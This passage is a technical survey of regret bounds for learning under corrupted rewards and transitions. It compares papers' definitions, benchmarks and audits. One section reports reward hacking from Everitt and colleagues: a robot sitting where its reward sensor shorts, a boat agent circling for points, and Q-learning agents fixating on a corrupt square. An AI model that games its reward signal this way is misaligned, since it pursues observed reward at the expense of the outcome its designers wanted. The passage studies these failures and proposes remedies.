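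Corrupted transitions also complicate the choice of comparison policies. A fixed MDP always has an optimal Markov policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state and step, but a process that changes between episodes may not. Suppose an adversary sends the learner through state X in half of 10,000 episodes and through state Y in the other half, and then always to state Z. In Z, the action "left" gives reward 1 after X, and "right" gives reward 1 after Y. A Markov policy can't take the earlier state into account, so it collects at most 5,000, while a policy that uses the earlier state can collect 10,000.

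Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, study both comparators. They let the adversary control the transitions at only Λ of the H steps, such as one vulnerable router in a network, while it may change the losses everywhere. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, regret is at most of order

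against policies that remember the episode: H√(T(SA)^(Λ+1))

against Markov policies: H√(TS³A^(Λ+1))

apart from logarithms. With 10 states, two actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, the first bound is 400,000 for one vulnerable step and 8,000,000 for three, out of a possible 20,000,000. The Markov bound for three steps is about 2,500,000. The exponential cost depends on Λ instead of H. An algorithm that doesn't know which steps are vulnerable has regret that grows like T^(2/3).

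### Bounds that grow with the amount of corruption

Most work instead lets the adversary corrupt any step but limits the total corruption. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) defines C as the number of episodes the adversary corrupts. The adversary sees the learner's policy, which may be randomized, before each episode and can replace the whole process.

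Their regret uses corrupted values and the strictest comparator, the best policy for each separate episode. In the shop example, this means sending B to the first 4,000 customers and A to the rest, for a total of 68,000. Against this comparator, always sending A has regret 20,000, always sending B has 18,000, and the shop that switches has 0.

Such a demanding comparator is manageable only because C limits how often the process changes. In an uncorrupted episode, the best policy is π*, so the regret is the same as with clean values. In a corrupted episode, regret is at most H. Together these give

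regret against the best policy in each episode ≤ Σₜ [V(π*, M) − V(πₜ, M)] + CH

The rest of the analysis bounds the sum on the right, so the theorem in effect bounds regret in clean values, although it defines regret differently. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues show that an extra term of order CH is unavoidable. Their example is H separate bandits played one after another, where the adversary gives a reward only for the action the learner is least likely to take.

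Their algorithm adapts the parallel copies of arm elimination from the earlier bandit paper by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme. Sampling the remaining actions evenly no longer works, because reaching an important state may require a particular action at every step, and random choices rarely produce the whole sequence. A more cautious copy may also visit different states from the copy it checks. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches to a more cautious copy mid-episode, in a state the less cautious copy has just reached.

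The resulting bound multiplies C by the regret without corruption. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the product with a sum but still have a term of order C², and their algorithm requires too much computation to be practical. Wei and colleagues reduce this term to C without requiring the learner to know C. They measure regret with a clean comparator and clean values, and their bound is of order

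min{1/Δ, √T} + C

where Δ is the difference in value between the best policy and the next best. Their method runs several algorithms at once, each designed for a different assumed corruption level.

1. Like the parallel copies of arm elimination, the algorithms that assume more corruption run less often, which keeps the cost of their extra caution small.
2. The method compares the observed rewards of the algorithms, adjusted for how often each one ran.
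3. If an algorithm that assumes little corruption does clearly worse than a more cautious one, its assumption was probably wrong. The method then restarts without the least cautious algorithm.

Jin and colleagues use a corrupted comparator and corrupted values. They don't assume that a clean process exists. Their transition corruption, Cᴾ, is the total distance between the actual transition probabilities and whichever fixed ones come closest to them overall. Reward corruption, Cᴸ, is separate. The adversary chooses all the processes before the game, so the comparator would have faced the same ones as the learner. (For adversaries that react, *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves √T policy regret under an assumption about how they respond.) The regret bound of Jin and colleagues is of order

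√T + Cᴾ

whatever the value of Cᴸ. The algorithm doesn't need to know Cᴾ. If it does, regret is also at most of order U + √(UCᴸ) + Cᴾ when the losses meet the self-bounding constraint, with a slightly different U from the one above.

Jin and colleagues note that regret measured with clean values differs from regret measured with corrupted values by at most the order of Cᴾ + Cᴸ. Their bound therefore implies a bound of order √T + Cᴾ + Cᴸ on clean values, which matches the √T + C bound of Wei and colleagues. As with Ito's bound for expert advice, converting a clean-value bound into a corrupted-value bound gives a much weaker result, because it leaves a term of order Cᴸ.

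The combination lock shows why Cᴾ must appear in the regret bound even when regret is measured on corrupted values. If the adversary runs the lock for n < 2^H episodes and then makes every policy earn the same reward, the learner's regret is of order n. The transition corruption is at most 2Hn, so regret must be at least of order Cᴾ/H. Corrupting rewards to hide the best policy also lowers that policy's measured value, but in the lock the transitions hide the best policy while it keeps earning the high reward.

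The examples below are for a million episodes, each with a total reward of at most 1. They omit constants, gaps, logarithms and the numbers of states, actions and steps.

| Work | Comparator and values | Bound | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues | Best policy in each episode, corrupted | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | More than T |
| Chen, Du and Jamieson | Clean, clean | √T + C² | 11,000 | More than T |
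| Wei and colleagues | Clean, clean | √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Jin and colleagues | Corrupted, corrupted | √T + Cᴾ | 1,100 | 2,000 |

The same attack gives a different C in each row. One diverted offer in the shop example is 1 corrupted episode for Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues. For Jin and colleagues it is 1.6, because the probability of subscribing falls by 0.8 and the probability of not subscribing rises by 0.8. Wei and colleagues take the largest possible change in the expected sum of a step's reward and the next state's value, and multiply it by H, which gives 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. On their scale, where an episode's total reward is at most 1, the value of offer A falls by only about 0.73. With all 4,000 offers diverted, their C is 35,200, far more than 10,000, the most any learner could lose.

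### Rewards that are wrong in the same states every time

All of these models limit the total corruption. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers errors that never stop. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so the robot always observes the maximum reward there. In another, an agent trained on a boat-racing game gets a high score by going in circles and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

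"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" defines a corrupt reward MDP, in which each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a fixed corruption function turns it into the observed reward. The agent doesn't know the true rewards or the corruption function, but it knows a class of possible environments. Regret is the expected total true reward of the best policy for the actual environment, minus the agent's expected total true reward. The worst-case regret is the largest regret over the class. True rewards determine both the best policy and its value, although the task doesn't restart in episodes. If regret were measured on observed rewards instead, a robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward would have no regret.

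If the corruption function can be anything, no agent does well. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, and its proof resembles the proofs of lower bounds for bandits.

1. Take any environment and make a mirror image, in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r. Choose the mirror's corruption function so that the observed rewards are the same as before.
2. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over t steps, its true totals in the two environments add up to t.
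3. Let the best policy in the original environment earn b and the worst earn w. The worst policy becomes the best in the mirror image, where it earns t − w.
4. The agent's two regrets add up to b + (t − w) − t = b − w, which is the largest regret any policy can have in the original environment. In at least one of the two environments, the agent therefore has at least half of that regret.

A budget C limits this argument to a loss of about C/2, because the adversary can hide the true rewards only until the budget runs out. In Everitt and colleagues' model, a single corrupt state can use up any budget. If the shower's reward is wrong by 1, the largest change in every step is 1, so C = T and a bound of order √T + C is useless. A budgeted adversary can corrupt rewards anywhere for a limited time, while a corrupt state is in one place but misleads the agent on every visit, so more data from the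 shower doesn't help.

#### Limiting how many states are corrupt

Everitt and colleagues therefore limit the number of corrupt states. Some states are known to be safe, such as the laboratory where the designers built the robot, and at most q of the others are corrupt. To make the task easier, they also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. More precisely, for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have true reward below δ.

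Even so, two natural agents fail: one that maximizes observed reward, and one that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximizes expected true reward. Suppose there are 10 risky states with observed rewards 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After exploring, the evidence-based agent settles in the state that looks best given its prior beliefs. In another environment with the same observations, that state has a true reward of 0.1, while a state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt, but from then on the agent gets 0.9 less reward per step than the best policy. With n risky states, the loss per step is 1 − 1/n for both agents. Further exploration cannot help, because an agent learns about a state's reward only in that state.

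#### Richer feedback

One possible remedy for that limitation is what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, where the agent can learn about one state's reward while in another, and corruption depends on the state it observes from. Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and rewards are 0 or 1.

- An ordinary agent sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1).
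- A decoupled agent sees (0, 1) from both states. Any other answer would require both states to be corrupt, so the true rewards are (0, 1).

The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that state from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, because then a majority vote is always right. If this holds for every state, the agent learns all the true rewards in finite expected time, and the evidence-based agent's average regret per step falls to zero.

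Everitt and colleagues use this condition to compare ways of teaching an agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only when there is no corruption. A human supervisor's careful evaluations can meet it, because the agent can receive them in the laboratory. So can stories that describe good and bad outcomes, because the agent can hear them in many places. Inferring the goal from a person's actions is a borderline case, since those actions mostly provide information about nearby states. In one example, an agent misreads the person's action in a certain state, concludes the person wants to stay there, and never leaves. The bandit audits discussed earlier are a similar remedy, because a trusted check provides the same information as an observation from a safe state.

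#### Choosing at random among good states

When richer feedback is unavailable, Everitt and colleagues recommend quantilization, an idea they take from Taylor. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with observed reward at least δ, and stays there. With n states in total, the assumption about high rewards ensures that at least (1 − δ)n qualify. In the worst case, q of these truly pay 0 and the rest pay δ, so the average true reward is at least

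δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)n))

A higher threshold raises the reward in the good states but leaves fewer of them to choose from. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which limits the average regret per step to at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. In the example with 10 states and two corrupt ones, it is about 0.69, which is lower than 0.9 but still large.

Randomizing helps because a corrupt state tends to be the one that a reward-maximizing agent prefers. The kind of randomness also matters. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with reward just below 1, and many other actions lead to a corrupt state with observed reward 1 and true reward 0. An ε-greedy agent nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantilizing agent chooses each state half the time.

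The guarantee is weaker if the agent has to keep moving to earn rewards. Choosing at random among good policies fails if most of them get their reward from the same corrupt state, so Everitt and colleagues' general version chooses among policies that depend on separate sets of states. They consider it unsuitable for practical use because of the data and computation it needs.

The experiment tested the simple version in a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Goal squares gave a reward of 0.9, and empty squares gave 0.1. The table gives average rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs.

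| Agent | Observed, 1 goal | True, 1 goal | Observed, 4 goals | True, 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. Judged by observed reward, it did as well as the quantilizing agents with four goals. With four goals, the quantilizing results are close to the 0.72 expected from choosing evenly among five squares. With one goal, both thresholds leave the same two squares, which should give a true reward of about 0.45. The result for δ = 0.8 is far lower, so the agent evidently didn't choose evenly between them. The grid also has too few rewarding squares for the theorem to apply.

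#### Later work

Later papers make other assumptions about how observed rewards relate to true rewards, instead of limiting the number of corrupt states. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that a proxy reward is correlated with the true reward in the situations that a given base policy encounters. A new policy may reach situations where the correlation fails, as the boat did when it started going in circles.

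Other researchers have made Q-learning itself more robust. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace a fraction of the observed rewards and aims for the best policy of the clean process. The algorithm's error is that of ordinary Q-learning without an attack, plus a term proportional to the corrupted fraction. A lower bound shows that this added term is unavoidable. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) lets each observed reward, and also each recorded next state, be arbitrary with some fixed probability. The corruption affects only what the learner observes, so clean values are the right measure, unlike in the shop example.

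These methods can recover the true rewards because most observations of any state and action are genuine. They would not help the robot in the shower, where every reward it observes is false.

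## Checking what a published bound or an experiment measures

The abstract of a paper on corrupted bandits usually gives a regret bound in terms of C but doesn't specify which rewards the regret is measured on or which changes C counts. Those definitions are in the problem setup, and a warning about other papers' definitions may appear only in a footnote. The steps below turn a published bound into one a designer can use.

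1. Find the formula for regret and look at the learner's term. It contains true means, true rewards or observed rewards.
2. Look at the comparator's term in the same way, and note which arms or policies the comparator may be.
3. Check whether the bound is on pseudo-regret or realized regret, and whether it holds on average or "with probability 1 − δ", which covers individual runs.
4. Find the definition of C. Check whether the algorithm needs C as an input and whether the theorem limits how large C may be.
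5. Choose the benchmark for the application by asking where the corruption acts. If it differs from the paper's, convert the bound. Switching between true and observed rewards adds 2C.
6. Work out the largest regret any learner could have, and find the C at which the bound exceeds it. From there on the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

### Reading the definitions

Papers mark true and corrupted rewards differently, so a formula with unmarked letters can mean true-reward regret in one paper and observed-reward regret in another. Gupta and colleagues put a tilde on the corrupted rewards and leave the true ones unmarked. Lykouris and colleagues leave the corrupted rewards unmarked and give the true ones a subscript. Ito marks the true losses with a prime, and Zimmert and Seldin mark them with a bar. Hu and Chen explain that some papers use a different regret, but mistakenly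 write it with their own notation for true rewards, so the two formulas as printed agree on average, apart from a sign.

A formula in a proof may also refer to a different kind of regret than the theorem does. *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) has a lower bound on pseudo-regret, but its three-part proof starts with realized regret and reaches pseudo-regret only in the last part.

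In contextual bandits, where the learner sees some information before each choice, the comparator is usually the best action for each situation rather than one fixed arm. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) uses the best action available in each round. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) also allows a weaker comparator that must spread its choices over at least a fraction h of the actions. Both papers calculate regret from the true reward function and mention corrupted rewards as an extension. A small regret against a weaker comparator is a weaker result, whichever rewards are used to calculate it.

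Definitions of C can differ even when the formulas look alike. Suppose visitors click on an advertisement with probability ½ and an adversary reverses every outcome. Lykouris and colleagues would count a change of 1 in every round, so C = T. Liu and colleagues count only changes in an arm's mean reward, which is still ½, so C = 0. The change in the mean is never larger than the average size of the change in the rewards, so if two bounds have equal coefficients, the one stated in terms of the means is stronger.

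The conditions on C can matter more than the bound. When C is unknown, Bogunovic and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order √(dT log k) + d^(3/2) C log T + C² for k actions in d dimensions, leaving out the failure probability. This holds only if C is at most √T / (4d(log log d + 18) log T). In two dimensions, that limit is about 0.5 at a million rounds and reaches 1,000 only after nearly 20 trillion. The bound extends to any C if the last term becomes C²d² log² T, as Bogunovic and colleagues mention, but with two dimensions, a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, that version is vacuous from about C = 11.

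### One example in numbers

Take two arms with a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and C = 1,000, and set all constants to one. Then log T / Δ is about 138. An observed-reward bound of the Tsallis-INF kind gives

log T / Δ + √(C log T / Δ) = 138 + 372 = 510

If the designer cares about true rewards, adding 2C raises this to 2,510. A bound of the form log T / Δ + C, stated directly for true rewards, gives 1,138. The direct bound is not necessarily better than the converted one, because they can be the same theorem. Liu and colleagues and Hu and Chen both list Tsallis-INF with a corruption term of C in their comparison tables. The numbers differ because those tables drop constants, including the 2 from the conversion.

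Exp3 ignores C and also has a regret guarantee. With its constant set to one, the bound is √(KT ln K), or about 1,180, though the actual bound is √2 times larger. The term √(C log T / Δ) alone reaches 1,180 near C = 10,000, and the whole observed-reward bound reaches it near C = 7,800. Above about 7,800, knowing that the rewards are mostly stochastic doesn't improve the guarantee.

Regret on true rewards is at most ΔT = 100,000, the regret of a learner that plays the worse arm every round. The table shows each bound's value at C = 1,000 and the corruption level at which it stops being useful.

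| Bound, with constants set to one | Rewards | C = 1,000 | No longer useful from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis-INF: log T / Δ + √(C log T / Δ) | Observed | 510 | C = 7,800 (Exp3 is better) |
| The same bound plus 2C | True | 2,510 | C = 48,600 |
| log T / Δ + C | True | 1,138 | C = 99,900 |
| BARBAT: log² T / Δ + C | True | 2,909 | C = 98,100 |
| BARBAR: log² T / Δ + KC | True | 3,909 | C = 49,000 |
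| SAMBA: (K log T + C) / Δ | True | 10,276 | C = 10,000 |
| Lykouris and colleagues: (log T + KC) × log(KT) / Δ | Observed | 292,000 | C = 340 |

The ceiling on pseudo-regret depends on the gap. In their introduction, Gupta and colleagues consider K arms with gaps of √(K/T) and remark that algorithms for the stochastic case might suffer regret proportional to T there. With two arms and a million rounds, that gap is about 0.0014, so no learner's pseudo-regret can exceed about 1,414. The corruption term KC in their own bound reaches this ceiling when C is about 700, the same level up to which they describe their algorithm, BARBAR, as robust on this instance. With the log² T / Δ term included, the whole bound is about 135,000 even at C = 0, far above the ceiling, so it rules nothing out for a game of this length. The example shows that the older bound of Lykouris and colleagues is weak, but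 it gives little indication of how much BARBAR would help.

Setting constants to one shows how bounds grow, but it can misplace the point where one bound overtakes another. Zimmert and Seldin publish their constants, and the tighter version of their bound gives about 2,000 for this example. Of that, 774 comes from the term 28K log T, which depends on neither C nor the gap. Exp3's bound, with its constants included, is about 1,665, so Exp3 has the better guarantee at C = 1,000. With the published constants, the crossover is near C = 500 instead of 7,800.

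### Comparing papers that use different regrets

Online convex optimization is a relative of the expert problem in which the learner picks a point in a region instead of one of N actions. *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (Sachs, van Erven and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound with a corruption term of D√(GC), where D is the width of the region, G is the largest slope of any loss function, and C is the sum of the largest changes in slope in each round. The paper describes a quantity in the bound's other term as the regret "with respect to the uncorrupted data". This means the size of the regret in a problem without corruption, not true-reward regret, and the learner's score still uses the corrupted losses. Converting to true losses adds at most DC, because a change of c in the slope changes the difference between two points' losses by at most Dc. With D = G =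 1 and C = 100, the corruption term is 10 before the conversion and 110 after it.

The table gives the main benchmark in ten papers. Logarithmic factors appear in the corruption term only where they multiply C.

| Work | Rewards used for regret | Kind of guarantee | What C counts | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Observed | Realized, high probability | Largest change per round, capped in every run | KC log² T / Δ |
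| Zimmert and Seldin | Observed | Pseudo-regret | Largest change per round | √(C log T / Δ) |
| Ito | Observed | Pseudo-regret | Largest change per round in an expected loss | √(C log N / Δ) |
| Sachs and colleagues | Observed | Expected, any fixed point | Largest change per round in a slope | D√(GC) |
| Amir and colleagues | True | Pseudo-regret | Largest change per round | C |
| Gupta and colleagues | True means | High probability | Largest change per round, as it occurred | KC |
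| Hu and Chen | True means | Expected | Largest change per round | C |
| Liu and colleagues | True means | Expected | Largest change per round in an arm's mean | C / Δ |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | True means | High probability | Changes to the chosen action only | C log T, plus C² if C is unknown |
| *CRIMED* | True | Expected | Probability ε of a corrupted observation, known in advance | None: ε changes the log T term |

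Regret on true rewards has a lower bound of order C, so a bound whose corruption term grows more slowly than C, for example as √C, must measure regret on observed rewards. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022), for instance, has a bound of the form R + √(CR), where R is the bound without corruption, so it measures regret on observed losses. A term linear in C doesn't show which regret a paper uses, because Lykouris and colleagues use observed rewards and still have a linear term.

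A √C bound on observed-reward regret can allow more true-reward regret than a bound on true-reward regret that is linear in C. At C = 4,000 the two bounds are 881 and 4,138, but the learner with the bound of 881 could have true-reward regret of up to 8,881. The usual mistake is to compare the bounds directly, which makes the √C bound look better by a factor of more than two in the example (510 against 1,138) and almost five at C = 4,000.

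Zimmert and Seldin write that their result improves on the pseudo-regret bounds of both Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues. The comparison with Lykouris and colleagues is direct, since both bounds are on observed rewards. The comparison with Gupta and colleagues is between √(C log T / Δ) on observed rewards and KC on true rewards. After the first of these is converted to true rewards, the improvement is the removal of the factor K, and the dependence on C is still linear.

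Ito's footnote on Amir and colleagues, described earlier, is a better example. Ito warns there that the two regrets differ and points to a remark that converts each bound to the other's benchmark.

Liu and colleagues convert in the other direction by listing the √C algorithms with a linear term and explaining why in footnotes. The footnotes need two corrections. Liu and colleagues recommend adding C, but the general conversion needs 2C. They also cite Lykouris and colleagues among the papers that use true rewards, but Lykouris and colleagues define regret on the corrupted rewards and treat the uncorrupted version as an extension. Neither error changes the order of any bound in the table, because each bound already contains a term at least linear in C.

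A bound can also look better because of its assumptions. Gupta and colleagues show that the factor K in their corruption term disappears, up to logarithms, if the learner knows the smallest gap, the best arm's mean, or C. It also disappears if the adversary corrupts each round independently with a fixed probability, or attacks only at the start of the game. So a later paper that proves a corruption term of order C under one of these assumptions has not necessarily improved on BARBAR.

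### Which regret an experiment plots

The same questions apply to simulations, where the vertical axis is often labelled only "cumulative regret". Liu and colleagues plot regret on true means. Their main experiment has nine arms with means from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, 100,000 rounds and corruption levels from 1,000 to 5,000. The attack comes at the beginning, in alternate rounds at the beginning, in the middle, or at random among the first 10,000 rounds. A second experiment varies the number of arms, with C = 3,000 and the attack in the middle. These are the average regrets for three of the five algorithms. "Mirror descent" is their baseline from the family with √C bounds.

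| Arms | SAMBA | BARBAR | Mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 630 | 2,011 | 2,038 |
| 8 | 884 | 8,814 | 2,840 |
| 10 | 1,055 | 3,599 | 3,323 |
| 30 | 3,534 | 10,696 | 10,189 |

SAMBA did best throughout. Its lead over mirror descent doesn't contradict any √C theorem, because those theorems bound regret on observed rewards, which the experiment did not report. With ten arms, SAMBA's observed-reward regret could be anywhere from −4,945 to 7,055, since the 2C inequality lets true and observed regret differ by up to 6,000. The BARBAR results are erratic, with more than twice as much regret for eight arms as for ten, so a few bad runs or an unlucky choice of gaps may have affected the averages. With 30 arms with means between 0 and 1, the best two are typically about 0.03 apart, and SAMBA's theorem then requires a learning rate below about 0.035. If Liu and colleagues kept the 0.05 from their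 first experiment, the 30-arm row tests the algorithm outside the conditions of its guarantee.

Zimmert and Seldin plot pseudo-regret on the losses the learner observed. In the alternating-phase test described earlier, every arm's mean loss rises and falls by the same amount, so each learner's true-reward regret equals its observed-reward regret, and the test cannot show how the two benchmarks differ.

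A simulation stores the true rewards, so plotting them alongside the observed rewards takes almost no extra work. In the earlier grid experiment by Everitt and colleagues, a plot of observed rewards alone would have made Q-learning look successful.

Suppose arm A has a true reward of 0.6, arm B has 0.5, and the game lasts a million rounds. For the first 300,000 rounds the adversary shows 0.4 for A, so C = 60,000. One learner switches to B immediately and stays there. Another also plays B during the attack but returns to A as soon as it ends. The table gives each learner's regret so far at three points in the game, measured against the best fixed arm up to that point.

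| Round | Stays with B: observed | Stays with B: true | Returns to A: observed | Returns to A: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 600,000 | 0 | 60,000 | −30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | −30,000 | 30,000 |

For the learner that stays with B, observed-reward regret is flat until round 600,000, because A needs 300,000 uncorrupted rounds to make up the deficit in total observed reward that the attack caused. True-reward regret climbs by 0.1 in every round. A flat observed curve beside a climbing true one means that the learner is keeping up with the arm that has the highest total observed reward, and that this is the wrong arm. The two curves don't show whether the attack is still going on, but a plot of the corruption so far, Cₜ, does. Plotting Cₜ also helps check the code, because the two regrets can differ by at most 2Cₜ at every round.

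An average regret curve can hide bad runs, whether regret is measured on true or observed rewards. An outcome that happens in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs, so testing a claim about the worst 1% of runs takes many more than 100.

### Estimating true-reward regret in a deployed system

A deployed system has no list of true rewards, but its operator can check some of them afterwards, for example by re-examining patients or confirming that a visitor was genuine. Unlike the checks inside a learning algorithm discussed earlier, this audit is used only to measure regret and doesn't influence what the learner does.

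If each arm's true mean stays constant, the operator needs only two things: the number of plays of each arm, which the log contains, and estimates of the true means. Hoeffding's inequality says how far an average of n randomly chosen audits can be from the mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

Lykouris and colleagues use a version of this that is √2 times wider.

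Suppose a site showed advertisement A 950,000 times and B 50,000 times. The average true reward in the audits is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. The ranges below use δ = 0.025 for each arm, so both estimates are within their margins with 95% confidence.

| Audited plays | Range for A's advantage over B | Range for true-reward regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | −0.20 to 0.40 | 0 to 186,000 |
| 2,000 random rounds (about 1,900 of A and 100 of B) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0 to 78,000 |
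| 1,000 of each | 0.006 to 0.194 | 320 to 9,700 |
| 10,000 of each | 0.070 to 0.130 | 3,500 to 6,500 |

The first two rows have very large upper limits because the audit cannot rule out that B is better, in which case the site made 950,000 mistakes instead of 50,000. Showing that A is better takes about 880 audits of each arm when the estimated gap is 0.1. After that, the uncertainty applies only to the 50,000 plays of B. The second and third rows both use 2,000 audits, but dividing them equally between the arms gives a far more useful answer than sampling rounds at random, because a random sample contains few plays of the arm the learner rarely chose.

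If the true means drift, plays of A in June don't show what A would have earned in March. The operator can then estimate A's true total from randomly audited rounds by dividing each true reward from A by the probability with which the learner chose A in that round, as Exp3 does with losses. This requires a learner that randomizes and records its probabilities. It works even if the adversary reacts to the chosen arm, as long as the true rewards don't depend on the choice. But the estimate is noisy, because if the learner played A with probability 1%, each audited play of A counts for 100 rounds.

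An audit also limits how much tampering could have occurred. If 3,000 randomly chosen rounds out of a million are all genuine, then with 95% confidence the adversary changed fewer than about 1,000 of the rewards the learner received. This limits C as Bogunovic and colleagues define it, counting only changes to the chosen action. Lykouris and colleagues also count changes to arms the learner didn't play, so the operator can't use this limit in their bound or in a 2C conversion that relies on their definition.

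A little tampering can also cause large regret. In the earlier attack on a learner that played A 100 times in 10,000 rounds, the adversary changed only those 100 rewards and caused a true-reward regret of 2,970. A random audit of 100 rounds would miss all the changes more than a third of the time, but auditing any one play of A would have revealed the attack.
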